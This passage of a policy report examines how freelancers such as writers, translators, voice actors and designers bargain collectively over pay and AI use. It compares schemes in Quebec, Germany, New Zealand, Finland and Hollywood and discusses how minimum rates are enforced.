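In *En route vers de nouvelles négociations collectives*, Hénault (2025), legal director of ANEL, the association representing publishers in the talks, explains the bargaining rules. Either side can ask the government for a mediator, whom the government pays, and both must attend the mediator's meetings. If mediation over a first agreement fails, either side can ask for an arbitrator to set the terms. An arbitrated agreement lasts at most two years and a negotiated first agreement at most three. The European Commission's guidelines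 give freelancers no comparable way to force a settlement.

UNEQ gave notice to negotiate on 7 November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The talks soon stalled. In spring 2023, the union withdrew its first proposals because its members had not given it a mandate, and its whole board resigned. In 2025, members approved new demands on writers' control over their rights, rules for promotional work, and pay (UNEQ, 2025). The union presented them in November 2025, and the publishers met its negotiators to discuss them on 20 May 2026, according to UNEQ's *Rapport d'activités 2025-2026* (2026). By June the two sides had not agreed on any rates.

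Much of this delay came from the writers' own organisation, so a right to arbitration would not have prevented it. Bargaining also costs money before it produces any benefit. UNEQ's members approved a 4% levy on income from new contracts with ANEL's publishers or with Sogides, a large publishing group. Non-members would also pay it, but members would get half back. Quebec's government has given both sides grants, and such support may be necessary in trades where most people earn little.

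An agreement with ANEL would not automatically bind publishers that aren't ANEL members, although UNEQ could negotiate with them separately. The government can also set minimum terms by regulation for artists no agreement covers, as the Gouvernement du Québec (2022) noted when it proposed the reform. Such a regulation could cover small publishers much as extending an agreement would.

Quebec's visual artists reached an agreement sooner, when two artists' associations signed with four large museums in April 2025. CNW's *Signature officielle de la première entente collective entre quatre musées* reports that artists who contract with these museums pay a levy of 3% if they belong to one of the associations and 6% if they do not. The associations had to persuade only four institutions, rather than an entire industry. But the agreement does not cover commercial galleries or companies that commission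 illustrations, and it is too recent to show whether the museums will buy less work.

Playwrights have had trouble agreeing with theatres on a basis for royalties. Their association, AQAD, was still negotiating royalties with a group of theatres in late 2025 (AQAD, 2026). The theatres had proposed new ways to calculate these payments, which AQAD found hard to convert into one common measure. Royalties had never been part of a collective agreement, so the two sides had no earlier formula to start from.

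### German newspaper freelancers

German law has let some freelancers bargain like employees since 1974. Section 12a of the Collective Agreements Act covers "employee-like" people, who are self-employed but depend economically on a client and need social protection similar to that of employees. They must do most of the work themselves. Most freelancers must also earn more than half of their income from one client, but artists, writers and journalists need to earn only a third.

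BDZV's *Tarifvertrag für arbeitnehmerähnliche freie Journalistinnen und Journalisten an Tageszeitungen* (2025) is the current agreement for freelancers at daily newspapers. BDZV, the newspaper publishers' association, signed it for six regional associations, and two journalists' unions signed for the freelancers. It covers full-time freelance journalists who earn at least a third of their income from one publisher or group, averaged over six months. In 2025, they also had to earn about €1,500 a month from freelance journalism.

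The agreement sets a price per printed line that rises with the newspaper's circulation. From February 2026, a news report pays €0.69 a line at the smallest papers and €1.27 at those that sell more than 100,000 copies. A 100-line report for one of the largest papers pays €127. If the paper's circulation falls below 100,000, the same report pays €111, even though it takes just as long to write. Rates for medium-sized papers rise by about 9% between the start of 2025 and February 2027.

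Some of the agreement's other terms would help freelancers when a client starts to use AI. A publisher must pay for an article that it ordered and received on time, even if it does not print it. To stop taking a freelancer's articles after at least six months of regular work, a publisher must give one month's notice. The notice period rises to three months after ten years and six months after twenty. However, the agreement does not specify how much work the publisher must order during that period, and a publisher that halves its orders instead of ending them may not have to give notice.

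A journalist can lose her protection because a client gives part of her work to AI, as under the European Commission's 50% threshold, but here she can lose it within months. Suppose a newspaper pays her €1,000 of the €2,400 she earns a month, then halves its orders. After four months, the newspaper accounts for only 32% of her income over the past six months, and she no longer qualifies for the agreed rate on the articles it still orders.

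The freelancer must also claim her rights from the publisher that decides whether to hire her again. The agreement protects her only after she tells the publisher she qualifies, and the publisher can demand that an auditor confirm her income. Freelancers qualify or stop qualifying as their income changes, so there is no reliable count of how many the agreement covers. The agreed rates do not show whether publishers pay them or have ordered fewer articles because of them.

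Designers have a similar agreement, but with a narrower group of clients. *Tarif- und Vergütungsvereinbarungen im Kultur- und Kreativbereich* (2016), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reports that the agreement set a basic rate of €76 an hour, which increased with how widely and for how long the client could use the design. The other signatory was an association of design studios, so a machine manufacturer that hires a freelance designer directly has no representative in these talks and does not have to pay the agreed rate.

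### German copyright rules and literary translators

German copyright law offers another way to set rates, even for freelancers who don't depend on one client. Since 2002, authors and translators have had a legal right to fair pay for the use of their work. If a contract pays too little, they can demand a better one in court. Under Section 36 of the copyright act, their associations can also agree "joint remuneration rules" with individual companies or with associations of those who use their work. Courts must accept pay under these rules as fair. This gives publishers a reason to negotiate, since following the rules protects them from lawsuits over fair pay.

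In Germany, the government cannot extend joint pay rules to companies that did not sign them, but courts sometimes use the rules as a guide. The Federal Court of Justice, for example, drew on rules for novelists to decide what translators should earn. But a court in Potsdam refused to apply newspaper rules from western Germany to a paper in the east.

The Börsenverein, the book publishers' main association, avoided negotiating by saying that its members had not authorised it to agree on joint rules. It gave this reply to a proposal that literary translators sent in July 2002, and repeated it in 2019, when it signed a new model contract with the translators that left their pay open.

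Translators reached an agreement with a smaller group of publishers in April 2014, after more than 50 lawsuits, according to CEATL's *New agreement on common rules on fees and royalties for literary translations* (2014). The rules set a normal fee of €19 per standard page, or at least €15 at publishers that had previously paid less. Translators also get a royalty of 1% of the book's net retail price on the first 5,000 printed copies, 0.8% on the next 5,000 and 0.6% after that. The Federal Court of Justice had already set a lower minimum royalty for all publishers, which for hardcovers is 0.8% from the 5,001st copy.

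Suppose a translator works on a 300-page novel that sells 10,000 hardcover copies at a net price of €20. Under the joint rules, she earns €7,500: €5,700 for the pages and €1,800 in royalties. With the same page fee and the court's minimum royalty, she earns €6,500. If the book sells only 4,000 copies, she still earns €800 in royalties under the joint rules, but none under the court's minimum.

A royalty has an advantage over a higher page fee when publishers can use AI instead of a translator. The publisher pays most of the royalty only if the book sells, so it adds less to the risk of commissioning a translation. A royalty is less useful to a translator who needs the money now, and it does not work for texts that nobody sells, such as contracts or manuals.

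The translators' association VdÜ collected details of 1,417 contracts from 2021 to 2023. Its *Honorarumfrage Buch 2023/24* reports that only 70 of them, or 4.9%, met all the minimum terms in the 2014 rules, compared with 9.6% in the previous survey. Many of the contracts were with publishers that never accepted the rules, so these figures don't show how often signatories break them. Translators also chose whether to report their contracts.

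The court's minimum royalties are a better test of compliance because they apply to every publisher. For first print editions, 38% of contracts fell short of them because the royalty was too low, missing, or deducted from the page fee, down from 49% in the previous survey. For later paperback editions, the share was 42%, slightly higher than before. A legal minimum evidently does not ensure compliance, even among established publishers with written contracts.

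Page fees have also lost value. The average was €19.27, only slightly above the normal fee under the rules in 2014. It had risen by 2.9% since the previous survey, while prices rose by 16.7% between 2020 and 2023. The 70 contracts that met all the rules paid more, €21.63 on average, but this does not prove that the rules raised fees, because publishers that can afford higher fees may also be more willing to follow the rules.

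There is no sign that the rules made publishers give up on translations. VdÜ's *Zur Einkommenssituation der Literaturübersetzenden in Deutschland* (2026) reports that translations rose from 12.4% of new books in 2015 to 15% in 2024. However, these figures measure share rather than the number of commissions, and few publishers paid the full agreed rates. The figures do not show how many recent translations began as AI drafts. Translators' average income before tax and social insurance was only €20,363 in 2024.

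Newspaper freelancers lost their joint rules altogether. In 2010, BDZV and the two journalists' unions agreed on rates for full-time freelancers in western Germany, including those who did not depend on a single publisher. BDZV ended the agreement in 2017, just as a copyright reform made joint rules easier to enforce. The journalists' union DJV had said the reform would let authors' associations go to court to stop companies from breaking the rules. Stronger enforcement makes leaving a voluntary agreement more attractive, though the timing does not prove that BDZV left for this reason. Freelancers who met the stricter "employee-like" test kept their separate agreement.

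Agreements with a single large company can be more specific. Germany's screenwriters negotiated a minimum of €61,000 for a 90-minute television film with the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, which commissions enough scripts to make separate talks worthwhile. A similar agreement with a publisher could set different fees for a book cover and a full set of illustrations.

### Screen workers in New Zealand

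After a dispute over the *Hobbit* films, a 2010 New Zealand law made most film workers contractors unless they had a written employment agreement. Contractors could not bargain collectively. The Screen Industry Workers Act, which took effect in December 2022, gave them that right without making them employees, whereas Hollywood's writers and actors bargain mainly as employees.

Under the act, an organisation of workers can negotiate with an organisation of production companies for a whole occupation, such as screenwriting. The contract sets minimum terms for all contractors in that occupation, whether or not they belong to the organisation. Workers can also negotiate with a single production company. Occupation-wide bargaining avoids two problems with the German rules, because coverage does not depend on how much a writer earns from one client and the contract can bind companies that stayed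 out of the talks. The act is separate from the Fair Pay Agreements that New Zealand repealed in 2023.

No evaluation shows how the act has affected pay or the amount of work. Its effects would also be hard to isolate in film production, because a few large foreign productions can change total employment from one year to the next.

### Subtitlers in Finland

Film and television translators often work for subtitling companies, which work for broadcasters and streaming services. In 2012, the Finnish broadcaster MTV outsourced its subtitling to one of these companies, BTI. Many of MTV's translators refused the new terms. Translators' unions later reached an agreement with several subtitling companies.

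Subtitling companies are easier to organise than the buyers of other translations, because there are only a few of them and they hire translators regularly. But they do not control how much a broadcaster or streaming service pays for subtitles. If an agreement raises translators' pay per minute of film, a company that signed may lose the order to a rival that did not, or the streaming service may ask for cheaper machine translation. An agreement that included the streaming services would make it harder to avoid the higher rate in these ways. No one has evaluated how the Finnish agreement affected translators' pay or the number of programmes they subtitled.

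### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who negotiates for clients | Whom an agreement binds | What it prices | Evidence on pay and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, federal | Federal institutions and broadcasters, or their associations | Signatories and all artists in the sector who work for them | Services, commissions and uses of existing works | No good estimate |
| Quebec, literature | The publishers' association | Its publishers and the writers they contract with, including non-members | Not yet agreed | No rates by June 2026 |
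| Germany, newspaper freelancers | Regional publishers' associations | Member publishers and union members who pass the income test | Printed lines and pictures | Agreed rates rose; effect on orders unknown |
| Germany, literary translators | Individual publishers | Publishers that signed | Pages, plus a share of sales | Average fee fell after inflation; translations' share of new books rose |
| New Zealand, screen workers | Organisations of production companies | Everyone in the occupation | Depends on the occupation | No evaluation |
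| Finland, subtitlers | Individual subtitling companies | Companies that signed | Mainly minutes of film | No evaluation |

The right to bargain does not seem to be enough when publishers can refuse to negotiate, as in Germany, or when the freelancers' organisation is weak, as in Quebec. Agreements are also easier to reach than to keep up to date. German translators still use a page fee from 2014, while newspaper freelancers, who renegotiate regularly, have increases scheduled until 2027.

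All of these schemes leave out many of the people most exposed to AI. A translator of manuals and business letters who has thirty small clients, for example, would get nothing from most of the schemes. Her work is not literature under Quebec's law, and she earns too little from any one client to count as employee-like in Germany.

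## What can agreements require of clients that use AI?

Collective agreements can also require clients to disclose AI-generated material, ask permission before copying a voice, or pay when they replace a person with software. Hollywood's writers and actors have some of the most detailed terms, and German dubbing actors are in dispute over theirs. Most of these terms protect the pay of people whom clients still hire, and few protect the number of jobs.

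The table shows how each kind of term affects the three harms that AI causes freelancers.

| Term | Lost commissions | Lower prices | Correction work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and disclosure of AI use | Gives workers time to object | Makes it harder for clients to bluff about AI | Tells workers that a draft came from AI |
| Consent and payment for digital copies | Compensates the person copied, but not others who might have got the job | Can set a minimum price for the copy | No direct effect |
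| Limits on training AI with past work | May slow the development of substitutes | Little effect | No direct effect |
| Full rate for revising AI output | Can cause them if the client skips the revision | Stops clients from using an AI draft to justify a lower fee | Raises pay directly |
| Guaranteed human roles | Prevents them if the project goes ahead | Little effect | Can keep people in more skilled roles |
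| Fee for replacing a person | Makes replacement more expensive | Little effect | No direct effect |

### Hollywood's agreements of 2023

Film and television writers and actors in the United States usually move between productions, as freelancers do, but they bargain as employees. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2026 agreement, studios pay health contributions on what writers earn "in an employment capacity" (WGA, 2026). As employees, writers and actors avoid the antitrust risk that freelancers face when they agree on minimum pay. Federal labour law also lets their unions request information they need to enforce an agreement.

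The unions also know whom to negotiate with. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains for the major studios together, so a studio that accepts a rule on AI knows that its largest rivals have accepted it too.

Both unions went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers won terms that mainly stop studios from using AI to pay them less. The Writers Guild of America East's guide *Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI-generated text does not count as "literary material". If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to revise, it must pay the fee for a first draft, not the lower rewrite fee. It must also tell the writer that the material came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to.

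These rules address both lower prices and correction work. They do less about lost commissions because they apply only after a studio has hired a writer.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days and won rules on digital replicas, which are copies of a performer's voice or appearance. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a studio needs a performer's consent to create a replica with the performer's help. It needs consent again for any use that departs substantially from the script, and must describe that use in reasonably specific terms.

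If the studio uses the replica in scenes that the actor would otherwise have played in person, it generally pays the actor's daily rate for each day of work saved. An actor who earns $2,000 a day would get $6,000 if the replica saved three days. However, the studio itself estimates the number of days, which it must do in good faith, and it owes nothing extra for scenes in which the actor also performed.

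A synthetic performer, which AI generates without copying any identifiable person, is a greater threat to jobs than a digital replica of an actor because no actor is entitled to a fee for its use. In 2023, the studios promised only to notify the union if they used a synthetic performer in a human role, and to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any".

### What the 2026 agreements changed

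The writers' 2026 agreement keeps the earlier protections and adds a rule about training data, the material developers use to build AI systems. If a studio licenses writers' scripts to an outside company to train a commercial, publicly available AI system, it must notify the union. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. A studio that trains its own system does not have to notify the union. The studios did not agree to pay writers for training, which had been a key demand, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). The notice requirement may still help the union claim a share of the licence fee.

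The agreement's staffing rules, which do not mention AI, may do more to protect jobs, although they cannot prevent job losses if studios make fewer series. On many drama series for pay television and streaming, the studio must employ two of the show's writers during production, as well as the lead writer. Each position lasts at least 20 weeks, or the whole production if that is shorter. Previously, the rule applied only if the writers had finished their joint work on the scripts before production began. From January 2027, it will also apply if that work overlaps with production by up to three weeks.

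Screen Daily reports that the actors' agreement runs until June 2030 and that 91.4% of those who voted supported it. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several gaps that the agreement closes in the rules on replicas. The 2023 protections now clearly cover a replica that a studio builds from existing footage without scanning the actor. A studio that uses a replica someone else has already made must now pay at least the minimum daily rate for actors, whereas the price used to be negotiable.

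The agreement also protects the union's ability to strike. The 2023 terms let a studio use an actor's replica during a strike if the actor had consented beforehand, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas*. The new agreement generally forbids this. Freelancers would find it hard to win a similar rule. If copywriters refused to work until their clients raised fees, those clients could use a chatbot that isn't a replica of any particular person.

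The studios agreed to strongly favour human performances and stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". A studio has to show this value over both a human actor and a digital replica. If a studio breaks the rules, the union can go to arbitration and seek more in damages than a human would have earned.

The agreement does not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty itself will deter studios. He expects a dispute to take about a month, which is expensive for a studio that has already booked a crew. The same procedure would make little sense for a €300 illustration, because a lawyer's letter could cost more than the job.

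### A fee for replacing people

A fixed fee would be easier to apply to small commissions. Before the 2026 talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that studios using a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios ruled it out because they were not yet using synthetic performers.

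Advertisers had already accepted such a fee. DLA Piper, the law firm that led the negotiations for the employers, describes the terms in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025). If a synthetic performer appears in a commercial with at least one human in a main on-camera role, the producer pays 1.5 times a human performer's session fee, plus pension and health contributions. If all the performers are synthetic, the producer only has to negotiate with the union over a contribution, "if any".

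Suppose a commercial has two roles and each actor's session fee is $1,000. Replacing one actor saves $1,000 but costs $1,500 plus contributions. The agreement sets no fee for replacing both, which saves $2,000. The rule therefore discourages partial replacement much more than full replacement, even though full replacement is the greater danger for freelancers whose whole job software can do.

A replacement fee, which a client owes when it hires nobody, may also raise a legal problem for freelancers in Europe. A higher rate for revising AI text fits easily among the working conditions that the European Commission's guidelines protect. A replacement fee is less obviously a working condition, so a competition authority might treat it differently.

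### The dispute over German dubbing

In Germany, actors who dub foreign films and series usually work for studios that streaming services commission. In 2025, the actors' union BFFS and Netflix added AI terms to joint pay rules, a type of agreement that German copyright law also allows for literary translators. A separate February 2025 agreement between BFFS, the union ver.di and German film producers also covers generative AI, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *From Hollywood to Germany* (2025).

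The Netflix agreement, BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025), requires an actor's separate and explicit consent before anyone uses a digital replica of their voice in a role they were not hired for. The same applies to a synthetic voice made from their recordings, even if it doesn't sound like any particular person. But the agreement sets no minimum payment for either use, so an actor who needs work may consent for very little pay, and others may have to accept the same rate.

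The dispute is about another clause, in which actors give any consent Netflix needs to operate and improve AI systems using their recordings. A smaller organisation, the voice actors' association VDS, argues that the clause allows AI training and could undermine the consent rules. Voice actors began a boycott, which Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026) described as a grassroots campaign. Netflix replied that the actors had misunderstood its plans. The association's chair told The Independent that Netflix had also warned it would show programmes with German subtitles if the boycott continued.

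BFFS opposed the boycott, warning that actors who refused to sign would lose roles and fees. Each side commissioned a legal opinion, and the two experts disagreed about the clause, according to heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*. BFFS has more than 4,300 members and VDS fewer than 700. Judging representativeness by membership would favour BFFS, even though it represents actors in general and VDS specialises in voice work. If a government extends an agreement to a small trade, it may need to ask what that trade's own workers think.

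Netflix has since replaced the German voices of two central characters in an animated *Stranger Things* series, according to heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*. *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Netflix had also recast roles in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat*. These actors lost work because they rejected terms on AI, before any AI system took their roles. Their refusal would have had more force if no other actor had been willing to replace them.

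The association has complained to Germany's competition authority that Netflix may be abusing its market position towards voice actors, and has supported a complaint to Berlin's data protection authority (Hesse, *Netflix unter Druck*, 2026). In November, the voice actor Matti Klemm announced plans to sue Netflix (dpa-AFX, *Synchronsprecher will gegen Netflix wegen Stimme in KI-Training klagen*, 2026).

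BFFS and Netflix agreed on higher bonuses for successful productions. Schock (2026) reports in *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* that the annual fund will grow from €475,000 to €750,000 in 2027, with about €71,000 for the most successful series. Split equally among 50 actors, that would be about €1,420 each. The disputed AI clause remains in force, so actors who refuse to sign it get neither the work nor the bonus.

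An agreement for one group of workers can also affect another group's jobs. The 2023 Hollywood agreement allowed a studio to use an actor's digital replica to dub a performance into German without the actor's consent. Studios will need that consent for films and series that start shooting from July 2027. In American television animation, voice actors can receive further payments when a studio digitally alters their performance into another language, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025). Both rules help the original performer, but neither gives a say or any payment to the German actor who would otherwise have dubbed the role.

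### When full pay for revising AI text helps

The Hollywood writers' rule on AI drafts would appeal to copywriters and translators, but it could leave them with less work. Suppose an original article is worth €500 to a client and a writer charges €300 for it, which leaves the client €200 better off. The client can also generate a draft for €5 and pay the writer €120 to revise it into an article worth €450, which leaves the client €325 better off. If the original takes five hours and the revision three, the writer's hourly pay falls from €60 to €40.

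If an agreement requires the client to pay €300 for the revision too, the revised article leaves the client only €145 better off. A client who hires a writer would then do better to commission an original, but whether the client hires one depends on how much the unrevised AI draft is worth.

| Value of the unrevised draft | Client's choice if revision costs €120 | Writer earns | Client's choice if revision costs €300 | Writer earns |
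|---|---|---|---|---|
| €150 | Revised draft | €120 | Original article | €300 |
| €250 | Revised draft | €120 | Unrevised draft | €0 |
| €350 | Unrevised draft | €0 | Unrevised draft | €0 |

In the first row, the full rate restores the writer's old income, as intended. In the second, the writer loses the job, because the unrevised draft leaves the client €245 better off and the original only €200. The writer would have kept the job with a smaller increase. The client will pay for revision only if the fee is no higher than the value it adds, which is €450 − €250 = €200 here. The client would therefore accept a fee of €180, which would give the writer €60 an hour, as before. In the last row, revision adds only €100, so the client would not pay even €120.

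A full rate, like a higher fee for checking translations, is safest where clients can't risk publishing mistakes, as with medical instructions. For routine product descriptions, negotiators could set a lower rate for revision based on the hours it takes, and review that rate as AI improves.

### Clients outside the agreement

AI clauses normally bind only the companies that signed the agreement, so competitors that didn't sign can use AI to make the same product and charge less. Suppose a signatory can make a commercial with a human actor for $20,000 or with a synthetic one for $17,000. A replacement fee of $4,000 raises the cost of the synthetic version to $21,000, so the signatory hires the actor. But a company outside the agreement can still offer the synthetic version for $17,000. The actor keeps the job only if the advertiser thinks a human performance, or the signatory's other strengths,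 would be worth the extra $3,000.

Even a signatory may make products that the agreement hardly covers. Hollywood studios can negotiate pay freely for "micro-dramas", which are short vertical videos made for phones. If a studio starts to make more than an experimental number of them, SAG-AFTRA can ask to discuss minimum terms. If the talks fail, the union can publish recommendations for its members. Producers may try out AI first in new formats like this, because these have small budgets and few established stars.

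A government could extend an agreement to rival advertising companies, but the advertiser might then generate the commercial itself with AI. A rule for everyone who publishes advertisements would cover this case, but it would also cover banks, restaurants and car makers, and no organisation negotiates with performers on behalf of them all. A law might therefore be a better way to require disclosure of AI use in a dispersed market such as translation, though someone would still have to detect breaches.

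In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a study for the ILO, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) compared negotiations over AI in many countries. They conclude that talks achieve more where employers cannot easily move work beyond the reach of agreements and labour law, where workers have a strong collective voice, and where unions include different groups of workers. Hollywood actors meet the first condition fairly well when a film needs a well-known face, but a copywriter's client can use a chatbot instead of hiring a human writer.

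### Have these clauses preserved any work?

No study has measured whether AI clauses have preserved jobs or commissions. Doellgast and colleagues used interviews, documents and news reports, which can show how unions won a clause but not how many people would have lost work without it. Hollywood's clauses on synthetic performers have also had little testing in practice; the studios said in 2026 that using such performers was still hypothetical.

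Writers had fewer jobs after the 2023 agreement despite its protections. In its summary of the 2026 terms, the WGA attributes this to a contraction of the industry. The decline shows that good terms for each job are not enough to protect writers' total income, but it does not show that the AI rules failed, since a studio can cut its output for reasons unrelated to AI.

Some evidence suggests that unions can enforce AI clauses. The president of the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, told Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* that the union has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. The news organisation Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission. The union took the case to arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. The Microsoft-owned video game company ZeniMax must notify and negotiate with its union before introducing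 new AI tools.

Contract counts do not show how strict the terms are or whether they cover freelancers. The Politico reporters worked in the newsroom, so they could see the new tools and had a union contract to rely on. A freelance journalist may notice only that an editor has stopped offering work. To find out whether AI clauses preserve commissions, researchers would need to compare how much freelance work signatories and similar non-signatories assign before and after the clauses take effect.

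## Can minimum rates be enforced against small, anonymous or foreign clients?

Authorities can enforce a minimum rate most easily against large clients and platforms that handle payment. They would struggle to check small clients who hire freelancers directly, and they may be unable to enforce the rate against foreign clients at all. Even employees, whose pay is easier to check because they have payslips and usually a fixed workplace, often earn less than the minimum for their sector.

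### How often employers underpay

*The dog that barks doesn't bite* (Garnero, 2018) compared the pay that Italian employees reported in a national survey with the lowest wage in about 90 sectoral agreements. To allow for survey errors, it counted employees as underpaid only if they earned less than 85% of their sector's minimum. By this measure, 12% were underpaid in 2015, and their pay was about a fifth below the minimum on average.

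Underpayment affected 19% of employees in firms with fewer than ten staff, but only 4% in firms with at least 250. Many of a freelancer's clients have fewer than ten staff. The rate was 18.5% in the south and about 8.5% in the north-east. After adjusting for firm size, sector and region, the odds of underpayment were 2.5 times as high for women as for men, and twice as high for temporary workers as for permanent ones.

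Higher minimum wages did little for the lowest-paid workers in Italy. When the minimum rose by one percentage point relative to the median wage, the share of employees paid below it rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points. A higher minimum rate for freelancers could likewise lead to more violations and little extra pay if negotiators have no way to enforce it.

Underpayment appears to be even more widespread in South Africa. Flowerday and colleagues found that 69% of employees covered by bargaining council agreements in the clothing, textile, and metal and engineering industries reported earning less than the minimum between 2010 and 2014. The average shortfall was 45%. These figures probably overstate underpayment, partly because some employers had permission to pay less.

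South African councils often grant such exemptions. *Conditions of Employment and Small Business* (Godfrey, Maree and Theron, 2006) reports that 24 councils received 2,783 applications in 2004 and granted 73% of them in full. In 2020, 13 councils received 1,443 applications, according to the parliamentary monitoring website People's Assembly. The National Bargaining Council for the Chemical Industry's *Criteria for Small Business Exemptions Policy* allows exemptions of up to three years in the petroleum sector. An employer that applies at least discloses its lower pay, but one council told Godfrey, Maree and Theron that employers applied only for exemptions from the pension fund, and that the others "just lie low and hope they are not found".

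About 24% of clothing workers were at firms that had not registered with the council, judging by a comparison with the national labour force survey. The council had a reason not to look for these firms. Its member employers had 52% of the registered workforce but only 39% of the whole workforce, so finding them could have put the extension of its agreements at risk. An association of translation agencies would face the same conflict of interest, because each small client it found would make it less representative of the market.

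### What inspectors can do

South Africa's clothing council has its own inspectors, who can enter a workplace without a warrant and examine its records. *Developmental Enforcement?* (Godfrey, Collier and colleagues, 2019) reports that they may not enter private homes, where many workshops in the Western Cape operate. In the clothing town of Newcastle, two inspectors were responsible for 139 employers. Interviewees said that factory owners learned of large inspections in advance, for example when members of the team booked hotel rooms. Some owners then locked the gates, switched off the lights and told workers to sit quietly inside.

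Legal action against a factory can take up to a year. The council also tends not to take the last step, seizing the employer's property, because that would probably close the factory. One interviewee estimated that up to 25,000 workers would have lost their jobs over two years if the council had gone further. Employers who pay at least 80% of the minimum get 18 months to reach the full rate.

Such leniency hurts workers who could have been paid properly without losing their jobs. *Turning a ‘Blind Eye’?* (Garnero and Lucifora, 2022) finds that tolerating underpayment in Italy saves jobs, but fewer than people usually assume. The trade-off between pay and jobs may be worse for freelancers, because a client that has to pay a translator the full rate after an inspection can use AI for the next job.

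### Why freelance fees are harder to check

Labour inspectors rely heavily on records of working time. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *TCF campaign recovers $80,000 for workers* (2019) reports that Australian inspectors interviewed people and checked time and wage records at 371 textile, clothing and footwear businesses. They chose businesses with a high risk of violations, including some that used outworkers, who typically sew at home. Of the businesses inspected, 78% paid correctly and 52% met all their legal obligations.

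A freelancer who works for a fixed fee often has no record of hours that an inspector could check. Suppose the minimum rate for designers is €40 an hour, and a client pays €600 for a brochure. The contract estimates 15 hours of work, so the fee is exactly €40 an hour on paper. But the designer also spends three hours discussing the brief and four on revisions, and the platform keeps 10% of the fee. Her actual hourly rate is

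*F*(1 − *k*) / (*h* + *u*) = 600 × 0.9 / (15 + 7) = €24.55,

where *F* is the fee, *k* is the platform's share, *h* is the estimated number of hours and *u* is the number of hours left out of the estimate. To earn €40 an hour after the platform's charge, she would need a fee of about €978.

Garnero found the same problem among employees. About 4% of full-time workers in Italy received the correct monthly wage but earned less than the hourly minimum because they worked unpaid extra hours. He notes that inspectors find this harder to detect than a low monthly wage.

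AI gives clients another reason to dispute the estimate of hours. If the client insists that a designer with an image generator needs only six hours for the brochure, a fee of €240 also meets the minimum on paper. If the job takes her 12, she earns €20 an hour before the platform's charge. An inspector would have to know how long the work should take with software that changes every few months.

A minimum price per word or per page avoids most of this problem, because anyone can check the invoice against the length of the text. Clients may still pay less than the minimum, however. Many of the contracts that German literary translators reported to their association, VdÜ, fell short of the minimum royalties set by the courts.

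Enforcement also requires somebody to complain, and a client can punish a freelancer who does by not ordering again, without giving a reason. German newspaper freelancers face this problem because they have to claim their agreed rates themselves. An illustrator who earns 60% of her income from one publisher takes a large risk if she complains. A translator with thirty small clients risks less, but the missing money may be too little to justify a lawsuit.

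Rules on AI use are even harder to enforce. If an agreement requires full pay for revising AI text, the client can present the draft as the work of a junior employee. A fee for replacing a freelancer with AI would be even easier to avoid, because a client who hires nobody leaves no contract or invoice. The freelancer might see the finished poster or article, but couldn't easily prove how the client made it.

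### A German client and a designer in Bangladesh

Suppose a German company hires a designer in Bangladesh through an American platform. European Union rules generally let the two parties choose which country's law governs their contract. If the platform's standard terms specify California law, a German court would normally accept that. If they haven't chosen, the law of the country where the designer lives usually applies. Employees have extra protection against an unfavourable choice of law, but genuinely self-employed people do not.

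Germany could still require its courts to apply a minimum rate whichever law governs the contract, if it considered the rate crucial to the public interest. It would have to state clearly that the rate protects designers abroad. Neither the EU's platform directive nor ILO Convention 193 would normally bring this designer under German rules, because she works in Bangladesh. Even if she had a legal right to the German rate, she might have to sue in Germany to recover a few hundred euros from a client she knows only by a username.

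A national minimum rate can cover only freelancers who live in the country, or every freelancer whom clients in the country hire. Suppose a company values a brochure at €600 if a German designer makes it and at €400 if a Bangladeshi designer does, because communicating with the German designer is easier. The German designer charges €350 and the Bangladeshi designer charges €180. A brochure made with AI is worth €230 to the company and costs €20 to produce. The table shows the company's net gain from each option.

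| Minimum rate | German designer | Bangladeshi designer | AI | The company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €250 | €220 | €210 | German designer |
| €400 for designers in Germany | €200 | €220 | €210 | Bangladeshi designer |
| €400 for all designers hired by German clients | €200 | €0 | €210 | AI |

The broader rule prevents foreign freelancers from undercutting German ones, but in this example it also makes AI the company's best option. If AI left the company only €190 better off, the German designer would keep the job. The Bangladeshi designer gets the job only under the narrow rule.

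In other cases, a broad rule can keep freelancers in poorer countries from winning jobs. In Horton's experiment, a minimum that applied to everyone moved some work from Bangladesh to the United States. One alternative is a different minimum for each country. *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026) mentions the "Living Tariff", a project by the WageIndicator foundation to base a pay floor for the self-employed on living costs. Such a floor could protect the designer in Bangladesh from very low fees, but it wouldn't stop her from undercutting the German designer.

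Even counting the people such rules would affect is hard. The World Bank estimate that Dragstra cites puts the number of online platform workers worldwide in 2023 between 154 million and 435 million.

### Duties on platforms

A platform that handles payment may be the only organisation that knows both the client's identity and the freelancer's fee. It can also prevent violations. The platform in Horton's experiment blocked bids below the minimum, so nobody had to inspect thousands of clients or file a complaint.

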